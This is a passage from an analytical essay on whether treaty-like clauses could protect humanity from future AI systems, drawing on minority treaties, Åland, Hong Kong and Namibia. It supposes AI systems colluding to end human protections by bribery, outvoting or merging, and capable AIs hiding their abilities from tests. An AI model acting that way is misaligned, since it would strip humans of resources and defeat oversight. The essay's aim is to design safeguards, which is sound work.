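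The 1947 peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania raised a similar difficulty. They guaranteed human rights but gave minorities no special rights, and many states that had signed the earlier treaties took no part in them. Ten signatories of the 1919 treaty with Bulgaria, including France and Poland, did not sign the 1947 one. Amending a treaty normally requires the consent of all parties, but the United Nations Secretariat thought that peace conferences could do without the consent of states not directly concerned. It added that the minority clauses had given those states no benefit of their own.

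This reasoning is dangerous for any beneficiary because it may leave nobody whose consent is needed to amend or end a protective clause. The minorities' consent was unnecessary because they were not parties, and some parties' consent was unnecessary because they did not benefit. AI systems could rule out this argument by stating that each of them has its own interest in the clause, whether or not it gains anything from it.

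The study lists the disappearance of the beneficiary among the normal causes that end an obligation. It describes protection as "no longer necessary" where a territory's minority had been annihilated, as the Jews of some places had been, or forcibly transferred to another state. In August 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had decided at Potsdam to transfer the Germans of Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary to Germany.

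Some Germans were allowed to stay, and the Secretariat concluded that they had lost their protection too. It reasoned that a government entitled to expel them could take the milder step of letting them stay without special rights. If staying had restored those rights, the government would have had a reason to expel everyone. The argument is consistent, but it assumes the right to expel. By the same logic, if AI systems ever agreed that they could remove humans from Earth, any human they allowed to stay would have no claim to the old protection.

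For several countries, the Secretariat relied on a strict version of the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances (*rebus sic stantibus*). The facts without which the parties would never have made the treaty must have disappeared, and the new situation must make the treaty morally and politically impossible to apply. Even then, a state needed the consent of the other parties or a decision from a competent international body to be released.

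| Promises by or concerning | Finding in 1950 |
|---|---|
| Albania, Iraq | Suspended, because the League had gone |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Suspended for the same reason, and apparently ended when the Soviet Union absorbed the three states |
| Austria, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania | Ended, judging by the new peace treaties and, for Austria, a draft |
| Czechoslovakia, Poland | No longer in force, because circumstances had changed |
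| Yugoslavia | No longer applicable, at least to minorities that had helped its enemies |
| Danzig, Memel | Ended when the territories lost their separate status |
| Greece and Turkey, under their shared peace treaty of 1923 | No particular change that would end them |

A few other promises survived at least in part, including the Åland agreement between Finland and Sweden. But the United Nations Secretariat concluded that circumstances had changed so much between 1939 and 1947 that the system had generally ceased to exist.

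In Poland, for example, the German occupiers had killed a large part of the Jewish minority and other Jews had left, but a fairly large community remained. No later agreement had dealt with their position. They still lost the treaty's special protection because the country's borders and population had changed so much, in part through those killings.

The Vienna Convention would block only some arguments of this kind. A party cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach, but the mass murder of Poland's Jews was Germany's crime, so this rule would not have stopped Poland from citing its effects. Two systems could exploit the same gap if one destroyed most of humanity and the other then asked to be released. The requirement that a change radically transform the remaining duties is a stronger safeguard. Protecting fewer people is usually easier, so a fall in their number is a poor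 reason for release. A protective clause could settle the point by stating that it continues as long as any human is alive.

The study also shows how a merger can end a promise. Danzig had promised to protect its Polish minority, but after the war the city became part of Poland. If the obligation had survived, Poland would have owed it to itself. Something similar would happen if two AI systems replaced themselves with a common successor, as they do in *AI 2027*, because the promisor and the promisee would become the same system. The Secretariat also treated minority obligations as binding only on the state that had accepted them, so a state that annexed territory did not inherit them. If one AI system took over another's territory, humans there would keep their protection only if the agreement attached that protection to the people or the land.

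Not everyone accepts that the minority promises ended. A later chairman of the UN's Working Group on Minorities advised that no competent UN body had ever decided to end them, and doubted that the UN had the power to do so. His view fits the Secretariat's own principles better than the Secretariat's general conclusion does, because if a state needs consent or an official decision before it can rely on changed circumstances, a study by civil servants is not enough. The promises may have remained valid for decades, but the disagreement had little practical effect because nobody tried to enforce them.

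### Ten units reserved for humans

A clause that protects humans may not be safe even if system A cares about humans and system B cannot end the clause without A's consent. The brothers' sale and the collapse of the minority treaties might suggest that humans mainly need an ally with such a veto, but a simple example shows why that may not be enough.

For example, two AI systems, A and B, might agree to a clause that reserves ten units of resources for humans. A values the reserve as much as having 8 units for itself, and B places no value on it. If they ended the clause and split the reserve equally, each would get 5 units, so A would refuse. But ending the clause would raise the total value to the two systems from 8 to 10, so B could give A 4 of its 5 units in exchange for consent. A would end up with 9 units and B with 1, which leaves both better off, while humans would lose all ten.

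Any payment between 3 and 5 would work. In general, let *a* and *b* be the values that A and B place on the reserve, and let *r* and *s* be what each would take if they ended it. A accepts a payment *t* if *r* + *t* is more than *a*, and B is willing to pay if *s* − *t* is more than *b*. A payment that satisfies both exists exactly when

a + b < r + s

The veto therefore protects humans only if the parties together value the clause at least as much as their combined gain from dropping it. How they would divide the released units affects how much a party would receive for giving up its veto, but not whether the clause is dropped. In the table, the division is always equal.

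| Value of reserve to A | Value of reserve to B | Total value if released | A needs more than | B can pay less than | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | Clause ends |
| 12 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | Clause stays |
| 8 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | Clause stays |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 10 | Clause ends |

In the third row, B cares a little about humans. It would never have proposed the clause, but it cares enough to keep the clause in place. Many systems that care weakly about humans could protect them as effectively as one system that cares strongly.

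In the fourth row, A cares about humans as much as in the second, but a new technology has doubled what the systems can do with each unit. This is the most worrying change, because it requires no change in anyone's attitude to humans. It corresponds to Mohseni's result that an AI must care more about humans as its capability grows. The systems would probably not have created the reserve if the numbers in the first row had applied from the start, so the danger is that the numbers change after the systems sign. B can also repeat its offer every year, and A has to accept only once.

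The systems might shrink the reserve instead of ending it. Suppose A still values the ten units at 8, with 6 coming from the first two units, which keep humans alive, and only 2 from the other eight. The systems could release those eight units and take four each. A would then have 10, with 4 from its new units and 6 from the two still in reserve, so B wouldn't need to compensate it. B would have 4. Humans would survive but lose four fifths of what the agreement gave them. If A cares much more about human survival than human prosperity, this may be more likely than complete abandonment.

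All these results assume that the systems can transfer value to each other without loss. If half of any transfer were lost, B could give at most 5 and A would receive at most 2.5, less than the 3 it needs in the first row, so the clause would stay in place. With these numbers, a deal is possible only if at least 60% of the transfer arrives. AI systems would probably have many things to trade, such as energy and computing power, so losses may be small. But A also has to trust B to make the transfer after the clause is gone.

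The example also assumes that A would act against its concern for humans if offered enough in return. A system might instead treat its promise as a rule and refuse any offer to break it, as many people would refuse any sum of money to betray a friend. Designers who still had influence over a system's values might do more for humans by giving it such a rule than by making it care somewhat more about them. The rule can also fail, for example if the system interprets it so that accepting the offer does not count as breaking the promise.

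Under a majority rule like article 12, the other systems can end the clause without the friendly system's consent. Suppose one of five systems, A, values the reserve at 12 and the others value it at 0. Releasing its ten units would give each system two. If A had a veto, it would keep the clause, because it would lose 10 from the release and the other four would gain only 8 in total, too little to compensate it. Under majority rule, the four would outvote A. A could give two of them slightly more than 2 each to vote with it and still be better off than if it lost. But it would have to do so every time someone proposed a vote, and the others would soon learn to propose votes often.

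### What a human veto would change

These calculations do not include human wishes. People might need the ten units to stay alive, but that matters only to the extent that one of the systems cares about it. An enforced human veto would change this, because the systems would then need human consent as well and would have to offer people something they preferred to the reserve.

In the first row, the systems gain only 2 in total from ending the clause. That is the most they could offer humans without one of the systems losing, so people who need the reserve to live would refuse. But if new farming methods let people live equally well on six units, they might release the other four in return for medicine or a right to settle on Mars. Humans would be parties to such changes, since the systems could not act without their consent. This would also give humans bargaining power, as Clara had when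 she owned the road to the house.

If every person held a veto over changes, a single objection could block even an improvement that everyone else wanted. If a simple majority could consent for all, people in Asia, who make up most of humanity, could sell the sunlight over South America. Requiring both a large majority of all humans and a majority in each affected region would be safer. The systems might also obtain consent by deception, or by making life under the old terms unbearable. Consent should therefore count only if people had time to consider the proposal, independent advice, and the option of keeping what they had.

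Enforcement remains the main difficulty. If A and B ignored the veto, they would gain the same 2 units that they would otherwise have to share with humans. Deposits forfeited for a breach would help here too. If each had deposited 1.5 units, together they would lose 3 to gain 2. This works only if the body holding the deposits can resist A and B, and if they cannot first agree to abolish it and take their deposits back. The veto must therefore also cover changes to the veto rule and to the body that enforces it.

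A third system could guard the deposits, but A and B could offer it part of their gain to ignore a breach. In this example they would offer less than 2, so a guard that stood to lose more than that by betraying humans would refuse. If technology doubled the value of the reserve's resources, ending the clause would gain the two systems 12 instead of 2, and they could offer a far larger bribe. A deposit of fixed size would then also be too small. The penalty would have to grow with the value of the reserve, and the systems would have to agree to this at the beginning, while releasing the reserve was still worth little to them.

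## Who could hold the promise on humanity's behalf

If Clara cannot enforce the promise about her room, someone has to do it for her. Bruno can, as the promisee, because Adam made the promise to him. The brothers' aunt could act as a *guarantor*, an outsider who agrees to make sure Adam keeps his word. Or the brothers could transfer the house to a lawyer as *trustee*, who would own it but have to manage it for Clara's benefit.

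Bruno may lose interest or sell his consent. The aunt may die, or decide that Clara's room is not worth a family quarrel. With the lawyer as trustee, Clara no longer depends on Adam, but she needs someone who can sue the lawyer if he lets the roof fall in. Governments have tried all three arrangements with whole populations.

### Finland's promise to Sweden

The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland and had about 20,000 inhabitants in 1920, nearly all Swedish speakers. When Finland became independent in 1917, the islanders campaigned to join Sweden. In June 1921 the Council of the League of Nations left the islands with Finland but required guarantees for their Swedish character. Finland's promises to Sweden, the promisee, included that the islands' schools would teach in Swedish and that islanders could buy back land sold to outsiders. The League undertook to watch over these promises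 as guarantor.

*The implementation of an international Decision at the Local Level* (Jansson 2020) shows that Sweden did not negotiate especially well for the islanders. The islanders wanted to be able to buy back land from anyone who had lived on the islands for less than five years. Two of their leaders said the Swedish negotiator had intended this but had used wording that a newcomer could satisfy within a year under Finnish law. Finland refused to add the five-year requirement until 1939, when it hoped to win the islanders' consent to military service. They accepted the new land rule but rejected military service.

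Finland's promise outlived the League because Finland also owed it to Sweden. The Greek minority in Albania had no state in Sweden's position. In its 1950 study, the United Nations Secretariat treated Finland's obligation to the League as suspended but its obligation to Sweden as still in force, since the two countries had never been at war and nothing relevant had changed. In October 1950 Sweden told Finland that it considered the promise binding, and Finland replied a week later that its international obligations were unaffected.

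This explains why the promise remained valid, but not why Finland kept it. Jansson mostly credits politics: Finland's respect for law, Sweden's restraint, and the Soviet Union's refusal to let anyone fortify the islands. Jansson thinks the arrangement would probably have collapsed if Sweden had used the islanders against Finland as Germany used German minorities elsewhere.

Unlike most beneficiaries, the islanders can also block changes to the guarantees, because Finland has needed their assembly's consent since 1922. According to Finlex's *Act on the Autonomy of Åland* (1991), the present act, in force since 1993, also passed with the assembly's assent, and Jansson notes that any amendment needs a two-thirds majority there. This power mattered most in 1938, when Sweden, the promisee, sided with Finland in wanting to fortify the islands and make the islanders serve in the military. The assembly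 blocked the military service by declining to pass the law.

A party can use a veto to preserve an old promise but not to obtain a better one. A complete reform of Åland's autonomy act collapsed in 2026. *Efter haveriet* (Henriksson, 2026) reports that Finland's justice ministry is still pursuing some amendments for national security, and that Åland objects because they leave out things it considers important. Katrin Sjögren, the head of Åland's government, called the full reform's failure a hard blow (Smeds, 2026, *Lantrådet*). Humans with a veto over a protective clause would be in the same position if they later needed more land or energy than the clause reserved for them.

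### China's promise to Britain

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of December 1984, China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own courts, economic system and freedoms for fifty years after its return in 1997. The people of Hong Kong were not a party to the declaration. It named no court to settle disputes, and the group where the two governments discussed its implementation closed at the start of 2000. After that, Britain was the only party that could object, and it had only diplomatic means of doing so.

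On 30 June 2017 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, Lu Kang, called the Sino-British Joint Declaration a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. He said that it did not bind the central government in its management of Hong Kong and that Britain had no power to supervise the territory. The British Foreign Office replied that the declaration was a legally binding treaty, registered with the United Nations and still in force, and that Britain would keep monitoring it.

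Britain had the better legal argument, because the promise was for fifty years and only twenty had passed. But it could not take China to the International Court of Justice without China's consent. Britain declared a breach when China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, and in 2021 it declared China to be in continuing non-compliance. Its most useful response was to offer residence to Hong Kong people with British National (Overseas) status and their families. Well over 100,000 have moved to Britain, but this did not restore the promise for those who stayed. An AI system could offer humans a similar refuge only if it had territory where they could live.

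| | Åland | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Promisee | A neighbour with which Finland wanted good relations | A former ruler with little left to withhold |
| Promisor's view of the promise | Still binding | A historical document |
| Who can change the local constitution | Finland's parliament and Åland's assembly together | China's National People's Congress |
| Duration | No end date | Fifty years |

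Sweden looks more effective than Britain partly because its task was easier. Letting about 20,000 islanders keep their schools was a small concession for Finland, whereas China regarded protest in a city of seven million as a threat to its authority. Sweden never had to force Finland to do anything, so nobody knows whether it could have. Of Åland's protections, the beneficiaries' own veto would be the easiest for an AI agreement to copy. Without a veto, humans would depend on a promisee that, like Britain, might be right about the law but unable to enforce it.

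### Guarantors and interested guardians

Åland's assembly could complain to the League, but only through the Finnish government, which would add its comments. The assembly never complained, and Jansson thinks this was because the islanders saw little chance of success. Alarik Häggblom, the head of Åland's government, argued in 1974 that the guarantee had still been useful because it let the islanders believe that their future in Finland was secure. Spiliopoulou Åkermark accepts this view in *International guarantees for territorial autonomies* (2025). Jansson says the islanders valued the guarantee because they distrusted Finland, not because of anything the League achieved. An unused guarantee may well calm people, but the islanders' calm is not evidence that the League would have helped them.

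A separate treaty, the *Convention respecting the Non-Fortification and Neutralisation of the Aaland Islands* (1921), had a stronger guarantee on paper. Ten states signed it. If one of them broke it, that state's vote on the League's Council would not count. If the others could not agree unanimously, each could take any measures that two thirds recommended. But the islanders had no right to invoke the guarantee. In 1939 they collected 10,786 signatures against fortification, said to be 96% of the adults present on the islands. The League's Secretary-General could not formally accept the petition because it had not come through the Finnish government, which refused to deal with it.

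Every signatory approved the plan to fortify the islands, and the Council made no statement. The Soviet Union, which had not signed the convention, then stopped the plan by making clear it would not tolerate any change. It was protecting its own position in the Baltic. After the war, it blocked Finland's attempt to find a new guarantor for Åland's autonomy because it wanted no other power involved in Finnish affairs. Soviet motives were the same both times, but the first intervention helped the islanders and the second hurt them.

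Poland's foreign ministry was a more active guardian. *Poland’s Strategy to Neutralize the German Minority’s Petitions* (Chałupczak, 2012) uses Polish archives to reconstruct how the ministry handled petitions to the League from Poles in Germany. The ministry supervised the petitions directly, and Polish diplomats drafted them. The minority's organisations gathered the evidence and helped decide when to file. A petition was not supposed to demand anything Poland would refuse its own German minority, or to give anyone an opening to criticise the border.

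At the end of 1931 the ministry feared that two complaints by Germans in Poland would lead to a thorough examination of Poland's conduct. It asked the Poles in German Upper Silesia for as many complaints as possible, and they filed four. The Council declined to deal with the charges and sent them back to the local procedure. In January 1934 Poland and Germany signed a declaration renouncing violence against each other, and the Polish organisations stopped taking their grievances to the Council, as the ministry wished.

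The minority did benefit from having Poland as its guardian. Poland supplied money and legal expertise, and 12 of the 28 complaints that the minority made between 1922 and 1937 reached the Council's agenda. A Polish diplomatic protest in 1922 also seems to have helped reduce attacks on Poles. But Poland could delay or drop a family's complaint when that suited its own interests, even if the family had a good case. An AI system that brought complaints for humans might likewise hold them until it needed an advantage over a rival, and drop them when the two made peace.

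Upper Silesia also had a guardian with no national stake. Felix Calonder, a former president of Switzerland, headed the region's Mixed Commission for all fifteen years it existed and could raise a problem without waiting for a complaint. Spiliopoulou Åkermark, drawing on research by Michel Erpelding, reports that he handled more than 3,400 cases. Under the League's ordinary procedure, only 16 of 950 petitions reached the Council's agenda. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Calonder's opinions were not binding and he settled most petitions by agreement. They still suggest that a neutral guardian close to the people concerned can deal with far more grievances than a council of governments.

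### The trust in South West Africa

After the First World War, the League of Nations placed former German colonies and Ottoman territories under *mandates*. The power governing each territory had to treat the well-being of its people as "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa received the mandate for South West Africa, now Namibia. It was a trustee because it controlled the territory and was supposed to use that control for the inhabitants. It reported to the League's Council, and the mandate let other League members take disputes about the mandate's meaning to the Permanent Court of International Justice.

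When the League dissolved, South Africa refused to accept the United Nations as its new supervisor. It also brought apartheid, its system of racial segregation, to the territory. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the mandate was still in force, but South Africa did not have to obey an advisory opinion. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, therefore sued in 1960 to get a binding judgment. In 1962 the Court decided by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case.

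In 1966 the Court dismissed the case without ruling on apartheid. The judges divided seven to seven, and the president, Percy Spender, broke the tie. The Court reasoned that a League member could sue over promises in the mandate that benefited the member itself, such as freedom for its missionaries to work in the territory. But in its view, South Africa owed its duties towards the inhabitants to the League as a body, so Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in them. The Court also held that international law did not let any state sue simply in the public interest.

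Ethiopia could therefore have sued over an Ethiopian missionary but not over the treatment of the whole population. The inhabitants could not sue because only states could appear before the Court. The League, to which South Africa had owed the duty, no longer existed. The trust was still valid, but nobody could get a binding judgment against the trustee. If AI systems adopted a protective clause without stating that each of them had a legal interest in it, one system could use this reasoning to dismiss another's complaint.

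The United Nations General Assembly ended the mandate three months later, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's presence in the territory illegal. It then asked the Court what this meant for other states. In June 1971 the Court advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa had to withdraw. It also advised, by eleven to four, that UN members must not do anything that implied recognition of South Africa's rule there. It held that a supervisor could end a mandate for a serious breach even if the mandate's text did not mention that power.

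The 1971 opinion established that the supervisor could dismiss the trustee and that other states had to treat it as dismissed. It did not overrule the 1966 judgment, because the Security Council had asked the question and no state had to prove an interest of its own. South Africa stayed for almost two more decades after the opinion, until Namibia became independent in March 1990. The case shows that a trustee that already holds the land can be hard to remove, even when it is widely known to have lost the right to be there.

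### Who could do this among AI systems

The simplest guardian would be an AI system that is party to the agreement and cares about humans. Like Sweden, it would be a promisee, with its own resources, and it could demand a veto over changes from the beginning. But it could fall behind the other systems, as Britain fell behind China, or sell its consent. It could also disagree with humans about what is good for them. In 1938 Sweden, though not hostile to the islanders, thought that fortifying their islands mattered more than their objections.

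The parties could instead create a separate AI guardian that has no territory and whose only task is to protect humans. This resembles Calonder's position, but with a vote. Since two ordinary systems could outvote it, the guardian would need a veto over changes to the clause. If it cared only about human welfare, the others could bribe it only with a better deal for humans.

Such a guardian would still need chips and electricity. If the other AI systems supplied these, those systems could switch it off. A guardian powerful enough to resist them would be another ruler that humans had to trust. The League's High Commissioner in Danzig could veto treaties that threatened the city's independence, but, as Spiliopoulou Åkermark notes, such arrangements could not make up for the growing authoritarianism of the governments involved. The guardian's goal is another difficulty. Mohseni shows that an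 AI that cares about a measurable stand-in for human welfare protects humans less than its apparent alignment suggests. For example, a guardian that aimed to keep complaints low might make it hard to complain.

The parties could also build an enforcer together and hand their weapons over to it, much as the systems in *AI 2027* replace themselves with Consensus-1. No party could resist the enforcer, which would solve the problem of the weak guarantor. But it would create a worse form of the South West Africa problem, because the enforcer would control everything and nobody could dismiss it. If the parties kept the power to dismiss it, they could use that power to escape the clause, so they would also have to require human consent for dismissal. The enforcer, in turn, would have to accept being dismissed.

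The last possibility is to build the promise into the parties themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes this for AI agents that work for states, partly because it would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which might reveal military secrets. The treaty would serve as a technical limit on what the agent may do. The proposal builds on the written principles that AI companies already use to train models. The state would remain the party to the treaty, and the agent would not become a legal person with duties.

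Applying this to autonomous systems requires a further step, because they would have no state to instruct them and would write their own treaties. Humans would have to write the protective treaty first and train the systems to follow it before they became independent. The systems could then negotiate about everything except that treaty. The great advantage is that no stronger power would have to enforce the treaty, provided that the training works and lasts.

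Mohseni objects that all such institutions move the question of alignment to the enforcer without answering it. Laws that still bound AI after humans had lost their leverage would protect humans, but something would have to enforce them. The enforcer would be either another AI, in which case it would matter whether that AI cared about humans, or a constraint inside the AI, which is itself a form of alignment.

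The objection is correct, but moving the question may make it easier. Institutions can reduce the number of systems that have to be aligned, though not to zero. Suppose that developers have an 80% chance of aligning any one system, and that these successes are independent. The chance of aligning all five parties is about 33%. The chance of aligning a single guardian is 80%, and the chance of aligning at least one of three guardians is over 99%. If each of the three could veto changes to the clause, one aligned guardian could block a bad amendment. These numbers are only illustrative, and independence is doubtful because developers who use the same methods will tend to make the same mistakes. A veto also does nothing against a system that ignores it.

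### Why the promise should come early

Mohseni advises building commitment devices early, arguing that an AI gains from binding itself only while humans can still halt the development of more capable AI. Suppose humans and AI each get 10 units under today's arrangement. A more capable AI would raise the total to 100 but would then be strong enough to leave humans only 5. Humans who foresaw this would halt development, and both sides would stay at 10. If the AI could bind itself to giving humans 20, it would keep 80, and both would be better off. Once humans can no longer halt development, an AI that doesn't care about them has no reason to offer the 20.

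Britain obtained China's promise on Hong Kong while it still governed the territory, but the Sino-British Joint Declaration contained no mechanism for enforcing that promise after Britain left. Obtaining a promise early is therefore not enough. Human negotiators should use their leverage while they have it to secure vetoes, independent judges and deposits that will outlast it, even if they must accept a smaller promised share in return.

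The negotiators may also represent only a few people. Mohseni finds that whoever controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, has the leverage. In one of his computed examples, the small group that controls this supply stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI is not aligned at all. Everyone else needs a well-aligned AI much earlier to stay better off. If a few companies or governments made the early bargain, most of humanity would be third-party beneficiaries of it too, and would need their own rights against both the AI and the negotiators.

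People also cannot safely wait for tests to show that time is running out. In Mohseni's model, humans would halt a highly capable AI if they recognised it. If such AIs are not too common and would lose little enough by hiding their abilities, all of them hide, including the aligned ones. The test results would then look reassuring when humans most needed to act.

### Whether AI systems could bind themselves better than states

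A state cannot guarantee what its next government will do. Its leaders can sign a treaty and write it into the constitution, but their successors may still say it no longer binds them. AI systems might be able to give stronger guarantees, because they could let one another inspect their code, test copies in thousands of simulated temptations to break the promise, and build the promise into every successor. Two systems that could verify each other in this way would have less need for a guarantor.

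But researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its code or behaviour, and more capable systems may find ways to mislead even other AIs. A system could also let inspectors examine one copy while it ran a different one elsewhere. States have an advantage because they need many people's cooperation to break a promise. If a Finnish government had wanted to break its promise to Åland, it would have needed the help of judges, officials and members of parliament, and some of them would have refused. A single AI system that decided to break its promise might face no such internal resistance.

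AI systems could also use better methods of commitment for any purpose they chose. If they could bind themselves perfectly, they could commit to a settlement that excluded humans, who would then have no hope that the coalition might fall apart. Even a perfect promise between two systems does not help humans if the systems can release each other from it, so humans need a commitment that holds even when every system wants to drop it.

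States can rarely make such a commitment, because a later parliament can usually repeal what an earlier one enacted. AI systems could perhaps make one, if they could build the clause into themselves and all their successors. But a mistake in the clause, such as a definition of "human" that left out people with altered brains, would then last as long as the promise. The systems should therefore be able to change the clause only with human consent.
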